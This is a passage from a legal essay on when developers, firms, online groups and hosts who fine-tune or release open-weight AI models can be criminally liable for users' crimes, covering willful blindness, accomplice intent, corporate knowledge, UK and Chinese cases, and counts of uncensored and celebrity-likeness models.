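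The majority in *Jewell* replied that many drug couriers can truthfully say they don't know for certain what they are carrying. If the law required certainty, jurors could convict these couriers only by getting the facts wrong or ignoring the law. That is a good reason for a broader definition of knowledge, but it doesn't show that courts should be the ones to adopt it. Kennedy's objection is much weaker where legislatures wrote the broader definition themselves, as in states that adopted the *Model Penal Code* rule.

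He also observed that evidence of willful blindness is often evidence of actual knowledge. A prosecutor can therefore avoid much of the dispute by arguing actual knowledge first. The woman who canceled four tests after reading the first result, for example, very likely had actual knowledge.

Courts may also let the doctrine slide toward negligence. The Welsh legal scholar Glanville Williams, whom both courts quoted, called it an "unstable rule" because judges tend to forget how narrow it is. The lower court's mistake in *Global-Tech* supports him. This problem seems especially likely in cases about AI models. After an expert has shown them the exact request that produces the forbidden pictures, jurors may struggle to believe that the trainer never thought of trying it.

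Courts usually address hindsight with a careful jury instruction. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, jurors may not find knowledge if the defendant actually believed the fact was untrue, or was simply "negligent, careless, or foolish". This helps but can't remove hindsight entirely, so the defense should also take the jury through what the trainer had seen by the date of release, leaving out everything the experts found later.

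The complaint that the doctrine discourages testing is harder to answer. Suppose two developers release equally harmful models. One tested her model, found the problem, fixed part of it and released the model anyway, while the other never tested. A prosecutor can use the first developer's results to prove what she knew, but has nothing similar against the second. A cautious lawyer might conclude that clients should test less.

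The offense is supplying the model, so a developer who tests her model and then withholds it has committed no offense. One who repairs it has good evidence that she believed it was safe. Refusing to test can also be a deliberate step to avoid knowledge, but it amounts to willful blindness only if the developer already thought the problem highly probable. A developer who decides never to test, before any warning arrives, therefore doesn't meet the *Global-Tech* standard, even if a lawyer suggested the policy for that reason.

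Reading "high probability" broadly enough to cover him would also cover the hobbyist with the fantasy portraits. A legislature would do better to require something other than knowledge. The EU's safeguards test, for example, depends on whether the output was reasonably foreseeable and whether the protections were adequate, so a provider gains nothing by not looking. If lawmakers keep a knowledge offense, they could give a defense to developers who find a problem through their own testing and promptly withdraw or fix the model.

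## Releasing a harmful model for other people to use

The Ohio developer can be practically certain that one of the 10,000 strangers who download her model will use it to humiliate somebody. If supplying such a model were not itself a crime in her state, a prosecutor would probably have to charge her as an accomplice to that stranger's crime. That charge is usually harder to prove, because most US accomplice law requires purpose. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), Judge Learned Hand wrote that an accomplice must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about", and the Supreme Court still relies on his words.

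The rule protects people who sell ordinary things. A hardware chain that sells 50,000 crowbars a year can be sure that burglars will use a few of them. If that knowledge made the chain an accomplice, it would have to question every customer or stop selling crowbars.

### When a supplier's knowledge is enough

Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service in Los Angeles in the 1960s. He knew that some of his customers were prostitutes and that one was paying for 500 calls a month. "As long as they pay their bills we tolerate them," he told police. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to commit prostitution. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), the California Court of Appeal accepted that he knew what these customers were doing but found too little evidence that he intended to help them. Conspiracy also requires an agreement, but lawyers cite the case when discussing accomplices too, because the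 problem of inferring intent is much the same.

The court explained that a jury can sometimes infer a supplier's intent from his knowledge of the illegal use. It can do so if he has a stake in the crime, for example because he charges criminals inflated prices, as the man in Leeds might for his scam version. It can also do so if the product has no legitimate use, like marked cards, if a buyer orders far more than he could lawfully need, or if illegal uses make up much of the seller's business. None of these conditions applied to Lauria. There was no evidence that he charged prostitutes extra, nurses and entertainers had legitimate reasons to use an answering service, and by his own account only nine or ten of his customers were prostitutes.

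The seriousness of the crime matters too. The court thought that knowledge alone might be enough to convict someone who sells gasoline to a buyer he knows is making firebombs for terrorism. It held that knowledge alone is not enough for misdemeanors, such as the one in Lauria's case, and left the question open for felonies in general. So if a customer tells a trainer that he is planning a poisoning, and the trainer sends him a model that can help, a California jury could perhaps infer that the trainer intended to further the crime. But the trainer would have to know about that customer's plan, or be willfully blind to it. None of the court's examples of guilt by knowledge alone involves a seller who is merely certain that somebody will misuse the product.

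Some states have a lesser offense for helpers who lack purpose. New York's criminal facilitation law, for example, covers a person who provides the means for a crime while believing he is probably aiding someone who intends to commit one, if he in fact helps that person commit a felony.

English law is stricter with suppliers. In *R v Bainbridge* (1959), the Court of Criminal Appeal upheld the conviction of a man who had supplied cutting equipment to bank burglars. Knowing that they planned that type of crime was enough, even if he did not know which bank. Section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 covers anyone who does something capable of assisting an offense, believing that someone will commit it and that the act will help. The offense need not happen. Read literally, section 45 could apply to an uploader who is sure that one of his 10,000 users will commit fraud, and he would then have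 to prove he had acted reasonably. That reading is untested for AI models.

### Four Supreme Court cases about suppliers

The US Supreme Court has decided four modern cases about suppliers whose customers or users broke the law. All four were civil, so none directly settles when a supplier is guilty of a crime.

The suppliers lost only *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-sharing software, and a statistician found that nearly 90% of the files available on one of the networks were copyrighted. According to the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, both companies pursued former users of Napster, an earlier service that music companies had sued. StreamCast drafted advertisements aimed at those users, and both companies helped people who wrote in asking how to play copyrighted films. The Court held that anyone who distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use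 to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement, even if the product also has lawful uses.

The Court also counted it against the companies that they had not tried to filter out copyrighted files and that they earned more from advertising as people used the software more. Neither fact would have been enough by itself. Likewise, releasing a model without safeguards could strengthen other evidence of a person's purpose but not replace it.

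In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed by an ISIS gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and failed to remove its accounts. The statute makes a person liable for "knowingly providing substantial assistance", but the Court required more than knowledge. It required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", according to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The family lost because the companies had treated ISIS like their billion other users.

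*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) comes closest to criminal law. A federal statute protects gun manufacturers from most lawsuits over the criminal use of their guns, but not if they knowingly broke a gun law themselves. Mexico therefore had to show that seven manufacturers were accomplices to illegal sales that supplied drug cartels. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reprints much of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion. She had "little doubt" that such sales happen and that the manufacturers know it. But the manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico did not identify particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted. Someone can be an accomplice to a broad category of crime only if the help is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable", and failing to prevent crime is rarely enough. The cartels' preference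 for certain designs made no difference, since many lawful buyers like them too.

A person who uploads a model is like those manufacturers in that he reaches strangers through an intermediary, in his case the host. But he can often read the comments users post beneath the model, so he may know much more about them than a manufacturer knows about a dealer's customers.

*Cox v. Sony* (2026) gave suppliers even more protection. Cox, an internet provider, kept serving customers after repeated notices that identified the accounts being used to download music illegally, and a jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the verdict in March 2026. It held that a supplier has the necessary intent only if it induced the infringement or provided a service "tailored to that infringement", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary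 Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

Defense lawyers will cite *Cox* in criminal cases, but its reasoning may not apply there. The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and the majority did not want to expand a form of liability that Congress had not written. Congress has written an accomplice law for federal crimes, 18 U.S.C. 2. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, who agreed only with the result, objected that the majority had, without a meaningful explanation, excluded ordinary aiding-and-abetting claims even in copyright cases.

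The word "tailored" could also hurt people who fine-tune models. Internet access has countless uses, while an adapter may do only one thing.

### Backpage, FedEx and NanoCore

Criminal prosecutors have had mixed results against suppliers. In 2014, they charged FedEx with drug offenses for carrying parcels for illegal online pharmacies, allegedly after several official warnings. Four days into the trial they dropped the case without explaining why, so no court ruled on the company's intent.

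Prosecutors had more success against Backpage, a classified advertising website. Its chief executive pleaded guilty. In 2023, a jury convicted two other executives, Scott Spear and John Brunst, of conspiring to violate the Travel Act, which punishes people who intentionally facilitate crimes such as prostitution. Each received ten years in prison for this and other offenses. The jury convicted a co-founder, Michael Lacey, on only one count, money laundering, according to the Justice Department. His conviction is therefore a poor guide to what counts as facilitating a crime.

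Just Security explains the different outcomes with three factors: how specific the help was, whether the business mainly served criminals, and whether it tailored its product to them. The same factors help explain the case of Taylor Huddleston, an Arkansas programmer who sold NanoCore, a cheap program for controlling a computer remotely, of the kind support technicians use every day. Huddleston pleaded guilty in 2017 to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, and a judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison.

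| Factor | Backpage | FedEx | NanoCore |
|---|---|---|---|
| How specific the help was | Staff edited advertisements to disguise prostitution and coached advertisers on wording | Ordinary delivery, the same as for other customers | A working tool for taking control of someone's computer |
| Whether it served mainly criminals | The chief executive admitted that most of the adult advertisements were for prostitution | Online pharmacies were a small part of the business | Lawful uses existed, but he sold it on a forum popular with hackers |
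| Whether the business shaped the product around them | It pursued the adult market after its rival Craigslist left | No sign of it | Buyers could steal passwords and secretly turn on webcams |

NanoCore is the closest of the three to a model release, because Huddleston supplied a dual-use tool and his customers carried out the intrusions. He said that he had built it for people such as technicians and parents, and that he had disabled the copies of some buyers he caught misusing it. But in his plea he admitted that he knew some buyers had malicious plans and that he had intentionally helped them. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether the tool's lawful uses left a reasonable doubt about his intent. The case therefore doesn't prove that selling a dual-use tool on a hacking forum is enough to prove intent.

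In August 2025, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime." He was speaking about digital assets, but added that the law is technology neutral. His remarks are a guide to charging decisions but do not bind courts.

### Three model releases

Suppose a woman in Chicago removes the refusals from a general chat model and gives the model away. Forty thousand people download it, including novelists, nurses and some fraudsters. A prosecutor could argue that *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* were largely about failures to prevent harm, while she deliberately removed a protection. That difference matters, but the prosecutor would still have to prove that she meant to help with the fraud. The change helped all her users alike, and she charges nothing, so she has no stake in the fraud. She is probably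 not an accomplice. The case against her would be much stronger if a user complained that the model's messages weren't fooling enough pensioners and she sent him better settings.

If a man publishes an adapter named after a real actress, the name is good evidence that he meant the model to reproduce her face, but not that he intended sexual images, because people also make fan art and parodies. To find out whether he intended sexual images, an investigator should look at his sample pictures, the base model he recommends and his replies to users. If he advises someone who asks how to get nude pictures, he is helping with a specific misuse, as Grokster did when it answered questions about copyrighted films. That intent is also easier to infer if the adapter is named after his former girlfriend, because strangers have few lawful reasons to want the likeness of a woman they have never heard of.

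The person who released the adapter can be an accomplice only if a user commits a crime. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 generally makes it a crime to publish sexual images of an identifiable adult without her consent, including AI-generated ones, but not to make them and keep them private. A prosecutor relying on that Act would have to find a user who published one. In England, section 66I covers supplying the adapter, so a prosecutor there would not have to find a guilty user or prove what the supplier privately wanted.

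Another man sells access to a model on a criminal forum for $60 a month. He advertises that it writes messages that trick bank customers into giving up their passcodes, so he has stated the criminal purpose himself. All three of Just Security's factors count against him. He might say that he was only cheating criminals by selling them an ordinary chatbot under a lurid name. An examiner can test that story by comparing the model with its base model. If he trained it on 5,000 scam messages, his story is less plausible, because a fake would not have needed that training.

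If none of the seller's customers tried to commit fraud, a US prosecutor could not charge the seller with aiding a crime and would need another charge, such as conspiracy. In England, section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offense to supply an article knowing that it was designed or adapted for fraud. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the seller's purpose was fraud or that any customer used the model.

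### Publishing a model as speech

In the US, a person who publishes a model can also argue that the First Amendment protects the release as speech. Congress faced a similar problem with bomb-making instructions and in 1999 passed 18 U.S.C. 842(p), which covers information about making or using explosives and weapons of mass destruction. A person who publishes such information is guilty if he *intends* that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. If he gives it to a particular person, it is enough that he *knows* that person intends to use it for such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

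The two rules fit what publishers and tutors can know about the people they teach. A publisher of chemistry textbooks may be sure that a few of its million readers are dangerous, so a rule that required only knowledge could make its editors criminals. A tutor whose only pupil has told him about a planned bombing can refuse to teach that pupil. Prosecutors used the rule for publishing against Sherman Austin, who ran a website with bomb-making information. He pleaded guilty, and in 2003 a judge sentenced him to a year in prison.

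Someone who uploads an open-weight model is usually in the same position as the textbook publisher, so a prosecutor would have to prove intent. She would also have to show that the model counts as "information" about these weapons, which is another untested question. She could argue that the weights contain instructions because the model can produce them. The defense could reply that the weights are a tool and that no instructions exist until somebody asks for them.

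More generally, free-speech law gives legislatures a reason to require proof of intent. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government cannot punish someone for advocating crime unless the speech is directed at producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. Speech that gives practical help with a crime has less protection, but intent still matters. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed the families of murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a law against encouraging illegal immigration by reading it to cover only people who intentionally solicit or facilitate specific unlawful acts.

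A law that punishes publication without requiring intent is more open to challenge, though the Constitution does not always require it. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that recklessness is enough for criminal threats.

The Woodhull Freedom Foundation's *Woodhull Joins FIRE & the Reason Foundation for Amicus Brief*, which concerns the Backpage executives' appeal, objects that prosecutors treated the executives as complicit in advertisers' crimes even though they had no specific knowledge of individual illegal acts. That objection is somewhat persuasive for someone who only hosts advertisements, but less so for a company whose staff rewrote them.

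Courts have not settled whether model weights are speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another federal appeals court agreed that code is speech but gave the government more freedom to regulate what the code does, which in that case was decrypt DVDs. This reasoning is harder to apply to weights because nobody can read billions of numbers as an explanation. A developer could answer that researchers learn from studying weights, and that weights reflect choices about what the model should say. The status of chatbots' answers is also unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

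A legislature has much more freedom to punish the release of model weights on proof of knowledge or negligence if weights are not speech. Even if they are speech, courts may still allow rules aimed at what a model does. An offense that requires intent to assist a crime has a good chance of surviving a constitutional challenge in either case, so a cautious drafter will be tempted to require that intent even if it is hard to prove.

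### Florida's criminal inquiry into OpenAI

In spring 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over an April 2025 shooting that killed two people at Florida State University. The suspect had allegedly asked ChatGPT about weapons and about when and where on campus he would find the most people. Florida law treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, who is as responsible as the person who commits it. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, describe the inquiry as one of the first public attempts by a US state to hold an AI developer criminally responsible for a user's violence.

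The allegations Ramsden and Loring describe do not include any harmful aim in training, so evidence like the dataset and reward that would help convict the man in Leeds is of little use here. Uthmeier has instead subpoenaed policies and internal training materials on users' threats to harm themselves or others, and policies on reporting possible crimes to the police, from March 2024 to April 2026. Ramsden and Loring think he is looking for evidence that the company knew of a risk, made design choices despite it, and made public statements that did not match what it knew. They compare this with the evidence in a New Mexico case in which a jury found Meta liable for harm to children. But that was a civil case, and such evidence would more naturally prove recklessness than a wish for the shooting to succeed.

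*Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* (Sheppard, 2026) argues that OpenAI's developers would have a defense like Lauria's, since they had no stake in the crime and no desire to assist it. The prosecution's best answer under *Lauria* is that murder is serious enough for knowledge alone to establish intent. It would then have to show that someone at OpenAI knew about the user's plan, and a conversation stored on the company's servers doesn't prove that any employee read it.

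The investigation was still open on September 8, 2026, when Uthmeier said he would seek new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). This suggests that he doubts existing law is enough. He had also filed a civil case against OpenAI on June 1, and on September 28 he asked the judge to halt the development of new OpenAI models until the company adds safety measures (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). To get that order, he does not have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that anyone at OpenAI meant to help a killer.

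## Deciding whose knowledge counts in firms, teams and hosting services

To convict OpenAI of a crime that requires intent, Florida would have to identify whose intent it was. A company has no mind of its own, and each employee may know only part of what happened. The same problem arises in much smaller projects, because fine-tuning is easy to divide among several people.

Suppose a company in Boston releases a portrait model that four employees worked on. The first collected 2,000 photos of women from social media. She knew the women had not consented, but she had heard that the photos were for research on lighting. The second trained an adapter on those photos and some nude studies. He knew the adapter made nude pictures of the women, but a note in the folder said they were paid models who had consented. The third merged the adapter into the company's general portrait model without testing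 the result. The fourth uploaded the merged model after reading a two-line description.

If Massachusetts had the offense invented for the Ohio developer, which is knowingly supplying a model that generates sexual images of real people without their consent, probably none of the four would be guilty. The uploader supplied the model but didn't know about the nudity or the missing consent. The trainer knew about the nudity and the collector knew about the missing consent, so together the four knew everything the offense requires.

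### Adding up what employees know

Under the usual US federal rule, a company commits an offense if any employee, however junior, commits it while doing their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The company can be liable even if the employee broke its policy. But this vicarious liability requires one guilty employee, and the Boston company may not have one.

Some courts have let prosecutors prove what a company knew by combining what several employees knew. The main authority is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a decision of the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. The bank did not report 31 withdrawals in which a customer, James McDonough, collected more than that from a single teller by presenting several checks at once, each for less than $10,000. The trial judge told jurors that if employee A knew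 one part of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all." The jury convicted the bank but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers.

The First Circuit approved the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide their operations into small parts and should not escape liability because no single employee had all the information. The offense also required willfulness, which jurors could not establish by combining what different employees knew. They had to find either that one employee acted willfully or that the bank as an organization was "flagrantly indifferent" to its duties. There was evidence of both. According to a former teller, one of the head tellers knew that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once decided not to report him because he was "a good customer."

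Massachusetts's highest court took a narrower view in *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America, Inc.* (2010). A nursing home resident with dementia left the building in her wheelchair, fell down the front steps and died. Her doctor had ordered her to wear a bracelet that set off an alarm and locked the doors. An office employee had misunderstood an instruction and deleted the order from her treatment sheet, and a substitute nurse who did not know her saw no order and did not check. Prosecutors wanted to combine these and other lapses to convict the company of manslaughter, which requires recklessness. The court refused, holding that several people's negligence does not amount to recklessness and that at least one employee who acted, or failed to act, must have had the required mental state. It noted that most federal courts to consider the issue agreed, and it read the bank case as essentially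 about knowledge.

The doctrine survived in part. Goodwin's *Massachusetts Court Upholds Collective Knowledge and Veil Piercing* (2011) reports that a lower Massachusetts court approved a collective knowledge instruction in 2011 in a case against railway companies. Midpage's case summary, *Commonwealth v. Springfield Terminal Railway*, suggests that the court accepted the doctrine for statutory crimes that require knowledge. The invented offense is such a crime, so a prosecutor could try to combine what the collector and the trainer knew. The company's lawyers would reply that one charge in *Life Care* was *knowing* and willful neglect, and that the state's highest court refused to combine employees' knowledge on that charge too. If the offense required purpose, the prosecutor would have little to combine, because none of the four wanted to supply such a model.

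The D.C. Circuit (2010), another federal appeals court, criticized the doctrine in a civil fraud case against a government contractor, Science Applications International Corporation. The jury instruction would have let jurors find that the company knew its claims were false even if no individual knew and the company had taken reasonable steps to find out, which would punish poor communication as fraud. The court thought companies that kept their employees uninformed could still be held liable, because the statute also covered deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, and a company's structure can be evidence of either. A prosecutor can only partly rely on this reasoning, because a criminal statute that requires knowledge may not cover recklessness.

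A prosecutor often does better to ask why nobody had the whole picture. Somebody told the collector that the photos were for research on lighting, and somebody wrote the note about paid models. If one manager did both, he probably knew everything, and keeping the others ignorant does not protect him. Federal law treats a person who willfully causes someone else to do a criminal act as if he had done it himself. English law reaches the same result by treating the unwitting employees as his "innocent agents". The company would then be liable through him, and the prosecutor would not need to prove collective knowledge. Project briefs, folder permissions and the note's editing history could identify him.

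### The UK's senior-manager rule

Under English law, a junior employee's crime is usually not enough to convict the company. For most offenses, the law traditionally required a guilty person who represented the company's "directing mind and will", which in a large company meant the board and perhaps a few top executives. Parliament relaxed this rule for economic crimes in 2023. It has now extended the relaxed rule to every offense, according to HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences*.

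The extension is section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, 2026. If a senior manager commits an offense while acting within the "actual or apparent scope of their authority", the organization commits it too. A senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title, who plays a significant role in managing or organizing the whole or a substantial part of the organization's activities, or in deciding how to do so. The head of product at a 12-person start-up almost certainly qualifies, but the leader of a five-person machine learning team at a bank with 60,000 employees probably does not.

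Dechert's *Beyond the Directing Mind* points out that the rule also gives a company no defense for having reasonable prevention procedures. If the start-up's head of product ordered a nudification adapter against the directors' written instructions, the start-up could still be guilty, because he appeared to everyone else to have the authority to order it.

Section 250 does not let a prosecutor combine different people's knowledge. If the head of product knew only that the team was training a portrait model, the prosecutor could not add what the collector and the trainer knew. This limit matters less for the intimate image generator offense in section 66I. Its reasonable-person test covers all the circumstances, and the Act does not expressly require the defendant to have known them. Read literally, the test could make even the uploader guilty because of nude studies he had never seen. A court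 may well hesitate to go that far, at least for a junior employee.

An exception covers conduct that takes place entirely abroad, if the organization would not have committed the offense by doing the same thing itself. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns that this exception gives companies limited protection. It gives a UK company almost no protection here, because sections 46A and 66I apply to UK companies that act overseas.

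Directors can also be personally liable. Under section 66L, if a company commits the intimate image generator offense with the "consent or connivance" of a director, manager, secretary or similar officer, that person is also guilty. Section 46C applies the same rule to child abuse image generators and will take effect with the rest of section 72. In *Huckerby v Elliott* (1970), the High Court explained that a director consents if she is well aware of what is going on and agrees to it, and connives if she is equally aware but lets it continue without saying anything.

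Both words therefore require awareness. Some other UK laws, such as the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, also cover an officer's neglect, but sections 46C and 66L do not. A finance director who never asked what the new portrait model did has not connived. If she saw the nude sample pictures in a sales presentation and approved the budget without comment, she probably has. The sections apply only if the company itself is guilty, which section 250 makes easier to prove. A prosecutor could prove the head of product's guilt, use it to convict the company, and then charge the finance director with conniving at the company's offense.

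### Online groups and published datasets

Many people who fine-tune models work with strangers in chat groups, with no employer or managers. Section 66L covers an "unincorporated association", such as a club, and the people who manage it. English courts normally expect such an association to have rules and members who owe one another duties, so a chat channel that anyone can join is unlikely to qualify. A prosecutor who wants to treat the members as a group will usually have to charge conspiracy instead.

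The agreement in a conspiracy does not have to be written or spoken. Conspirators can join at different times, use false names and know few of the details, so long as they share the criminal aim. Suppose a man in a group of 300 asks for help making an adapter that generates nude images of a woman who streams video games. One member captions 400 photos of her, another trains the adapter and a third uploads it. A jury could easily infer an agreement among the four from the request and the coordinated work that followed, but members who only read the messages have not agreed to anything.

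People do not join a single conspiracy merely by dealing with the same person. In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), prosecutors charged 32 people with one conspiracy because many of them had used the same broker to get loans with false applications. The Supreme Court reversed the convictions before it because the evidence showed at least eight separate conspiracies, whose members had no interest in one another's loans. If ten customers each ask the same trainer for an adapter trained to depict a different woman, the evidence may likewise show ten separate conspiracies rather than one.

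In England, the plan must involve a crime by at least one of the people who agreed to it. The Criminal Law Act 1977 also requires conspirators to intend or know the facts that make the plan criminal, even if someone can commit the offense itself without knowing them. A prosecutor who charges a conspiracy to make an intimate image generator may therefore have to prove what the members actually knew. Section 66I would not require that proof if she charged the making itself.

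Someone who publishes a dataset has rarely agreed to a crime. A researcher who publicly releases 50,000 captioned portraits may expect a few strangers to train adapters that generate nudes, but she has no common plan with them. Her position would change if a trainer told her what he was making and she added more photos of the woman he wanted to depict. In England, she could also commit an offense without any agreement if a reasonable person would think she was supplying the dataset to help create intimate images.

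Even a dataset that seems respectable can have criminal uses. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Consideration of AI Openness*, used published Korean criminal judgments as training data to study the risks of openness. Courts publish such judgments to show the public how they apply the law, and nobody would say that a court had conspired with someone who misused them.

Kim and colleagues argue that people who *market* a model that teaches specific ways of committing crimes face more legal risk. Article 32 of South Korea's Penal Code punishes accessories, and the country's Supreme Court has held that an accessory's help can be intangible. But the prevailing view there, as in the US, is that a seller is an accessory only if a customer goes on to commit the crime. Kim and colleagues do not discuss what the seller must know or intend about customers' plans, which a prosecutor would also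 have to prove.

### What a host has to know

An uploaded adapter may sit on a host's servers alongside a million other files. Under section 66K, an internet service provider does not commit the section 66I offense by storing a file for a user if two conditions hold:

- When the user provided the file, the provider did not know that it was, or contained, an intimate image generator.
- On learning this, the provider promptly removed the file or disabled access to it.

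The exemption applies only if the user is not acting under the provider's authority or control. An "internet service provider" includes anyone who provides a service over the internet, so the exemption covers a model-hosting site. Section 46B applies the same rule to child abuse image generators.

The exemption is more generous than the "cause to suspect" defense for ordinary people who possess a child abuse image generator, because a host loses its protection only if it *knew*. The wording also suggests a different burden of proof. Under the Act, a host "does not commit an offence" if the conditions hold, while other defendants have a defense if they "prove" certain facts. A court might therefore require the prosecution to disprove the exemption once the host has raised it.

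But a host is usually a company, so a court must again decide whose knowledge counts. Suppose a woman reports that an adapter makes nude pictures of her. A contractor reads the report, looks at the sample pictures and closes the case by mistake, and no manager hears about it. If only senior managers' knowledge counts, the host didn't know what the adapter does and can leave it up. A court might instead follow *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), in which the Privy Council considered whether an investment company knew about its own large shareholding, which the law required it to disclose. Two employees had bought the shares without telling the board. The judges treated the employees' knowledge as the company's, because otherwise a company could avoid the duty by not telling its board. Under the same reasoning, what moderators learn would count as the host's knowledge, since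 the host appoints them to read reports. It is harder to say what a host knows if only an automatic filter has flagged the file.

The exemption protects a host for storing an adapter, but not for everything else it might do. If the host also runs the adapter for users, or its staff put it on a recommended list, a prosecutor could argue that the host itself has supplied or offered a generator.

### Two character adapters in China

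Two Chinese copyright cases tested how much a platform must do about adapters that its users train. Both were civil cases, and the courts asked whether the platform was at fault, which depends partly on what it *should* have known.

A platform in Hangzhou let users upload pictures and train adapters on them. Some users trained and shared adapters that reliably reproduced Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. According to the law firm CMS, the platform argued that it offered a neutral tool with many lawful uses and had a system for removing infringing material. The Hangzhou Internet Court nevertheless held it liable in September 2024 for contributing to its users' infringement and ordered it to pay 30,000 yuan (about $4,200).

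China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* explains that the court found the platform at fault in the particular circumstances, though it did not expect the platform to check every upload in advance. The character was famous, and infringing pictures appeared on the homepage. An image model's output is normally somewhat random, but the adapter made Ultraman's features appear consistently, so the platform should have foreseen the infringement. The platform also earned membership fees and rewarded users for publishing adapters.

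In the second case, a user named Li trained an adapter on pictures of Medusa, a character from the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*, and published it on the platform where he had trained it. On November 3, 2025, the Shanghai Jinshan District People's Court held that Li had infringed copyright by copying the pictures for training and by distributing the results (summarized in HLC's *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*). Li had to pay 50,000 yuan, according to the OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025), and the platform was not liable.

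| Evidence of fault | Ultraman platform (liable) | Medusa platform (not liable) |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Featured the adapters under "Recommendations" and "IP Works" | None reported |
| Complaints | No clear evidence of an easily visible way to complain | A working complaint and review system |
| Removal | Blocked the material only after the copyright owner sued | Removed infringing adapters promptly |
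| Prevention | Told users that it would not review uploads | Gave users notices about their duties and updated its screening |

The platforms used much the same technology, so the rulings differed because of how each company behaved. MLex's *China's AI copyright rulings diverge on platform fault, align on liability baseline* (2025) describes the courts as separating neutral providers from more active participants. That is plausible, but it is hard to say how much promotion mattered compared with complaint handling. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the cases in *Intellectual Property 2026* before the Shanghai judgment was public, and it is unclear from the summaries whether the platform in that case had also featured the Medusa adapter.

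The first court in the Ultraman case took the blocking and review measures that the platform belatedly introduced as proof that it could have acted earlier. When the copyright owner appealed, seeking a further finding of unfair competition, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court treated the same measures as a sign that the platform had no dishonest business aim, as Hogan Lovells reports. Evidence that a host fixed a problem after a complaint can therefore help both to prove carelessness and to disprove a guilty purpose.

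A platform that generates the images itself may have less protection. According to Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI service directly liable in a separate Ultraman case in February 2024 because the service's own system produced the images when users typed the character's name.

Section 66K requires actual knowledge, so a UK prosecutor could not convict a host merely by showing that it should have known about an adapter, but she could still look for the same kinds of evidence. An employee who picked the adapter for the homepage would presumably have seen its sample pictures, whereas an automatic ranking by downloads would prove much less. Most victims of nudification are private individuals whom no moderator would recognize, so the prosecutor could rely on fame less often than Ultraman's owner could. The best evidence of what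 the host knew may therefore be the victim's complaint and when somebody opened it.

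## Judging whether intent-based rules can govern open-weight fine-tuning

An investigator can take weeks to find out what one host knew about one adapter. Open-weight fine-tuning involves thousands of trainers and far more files, so a rule that works well in a single prosecution may do little about other cases.

### How many models, and how many people

Civitai is a popular host for image models, and its users can tag a model "Celebrity" to show that it depicts a real person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models with this tag by December 2024, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Most were LoRA adapters, which can be trained on a few dozen pictures in less than an hour. The models came from 2,804 accounts. Half of these accounts had shared just one model, and the most active had shared 975.

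Few of the tags reveal a sexual purpose. About 15% of the models also carried the tag "sexy", but only 77 carried "nude". Civitai did not allow sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid the "nude" tag. An investigator who relied on public tags would miss many people with a sexual purpose and might wrongly suspect some fans.

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites that host or list image models. By the end of May 2026 they had found 23,947 models, from 7,372 developers, that advertised a harmful service. They counted a service as harmful if at least one host's policy prohibits or restricts it, so the total includes lawful pornography and more than 9,000 models that may infringe intellectual property. They also counted copies and versions separately. Only 935 models were for likenesses of real people, perhaps because Civitai had banned such models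 in May 2025.

The newest count of text models with their safeguards removed, often called "uncensored" models, is in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). It lists 12,360 project pages on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, including 3,471 original models and 8,164 repackaged copies. Producers made about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when a free tool automated most of the work, and about 338 a month after that. An AI model sorted the pages and nobody measured its accuracy, so the totals are approximate.

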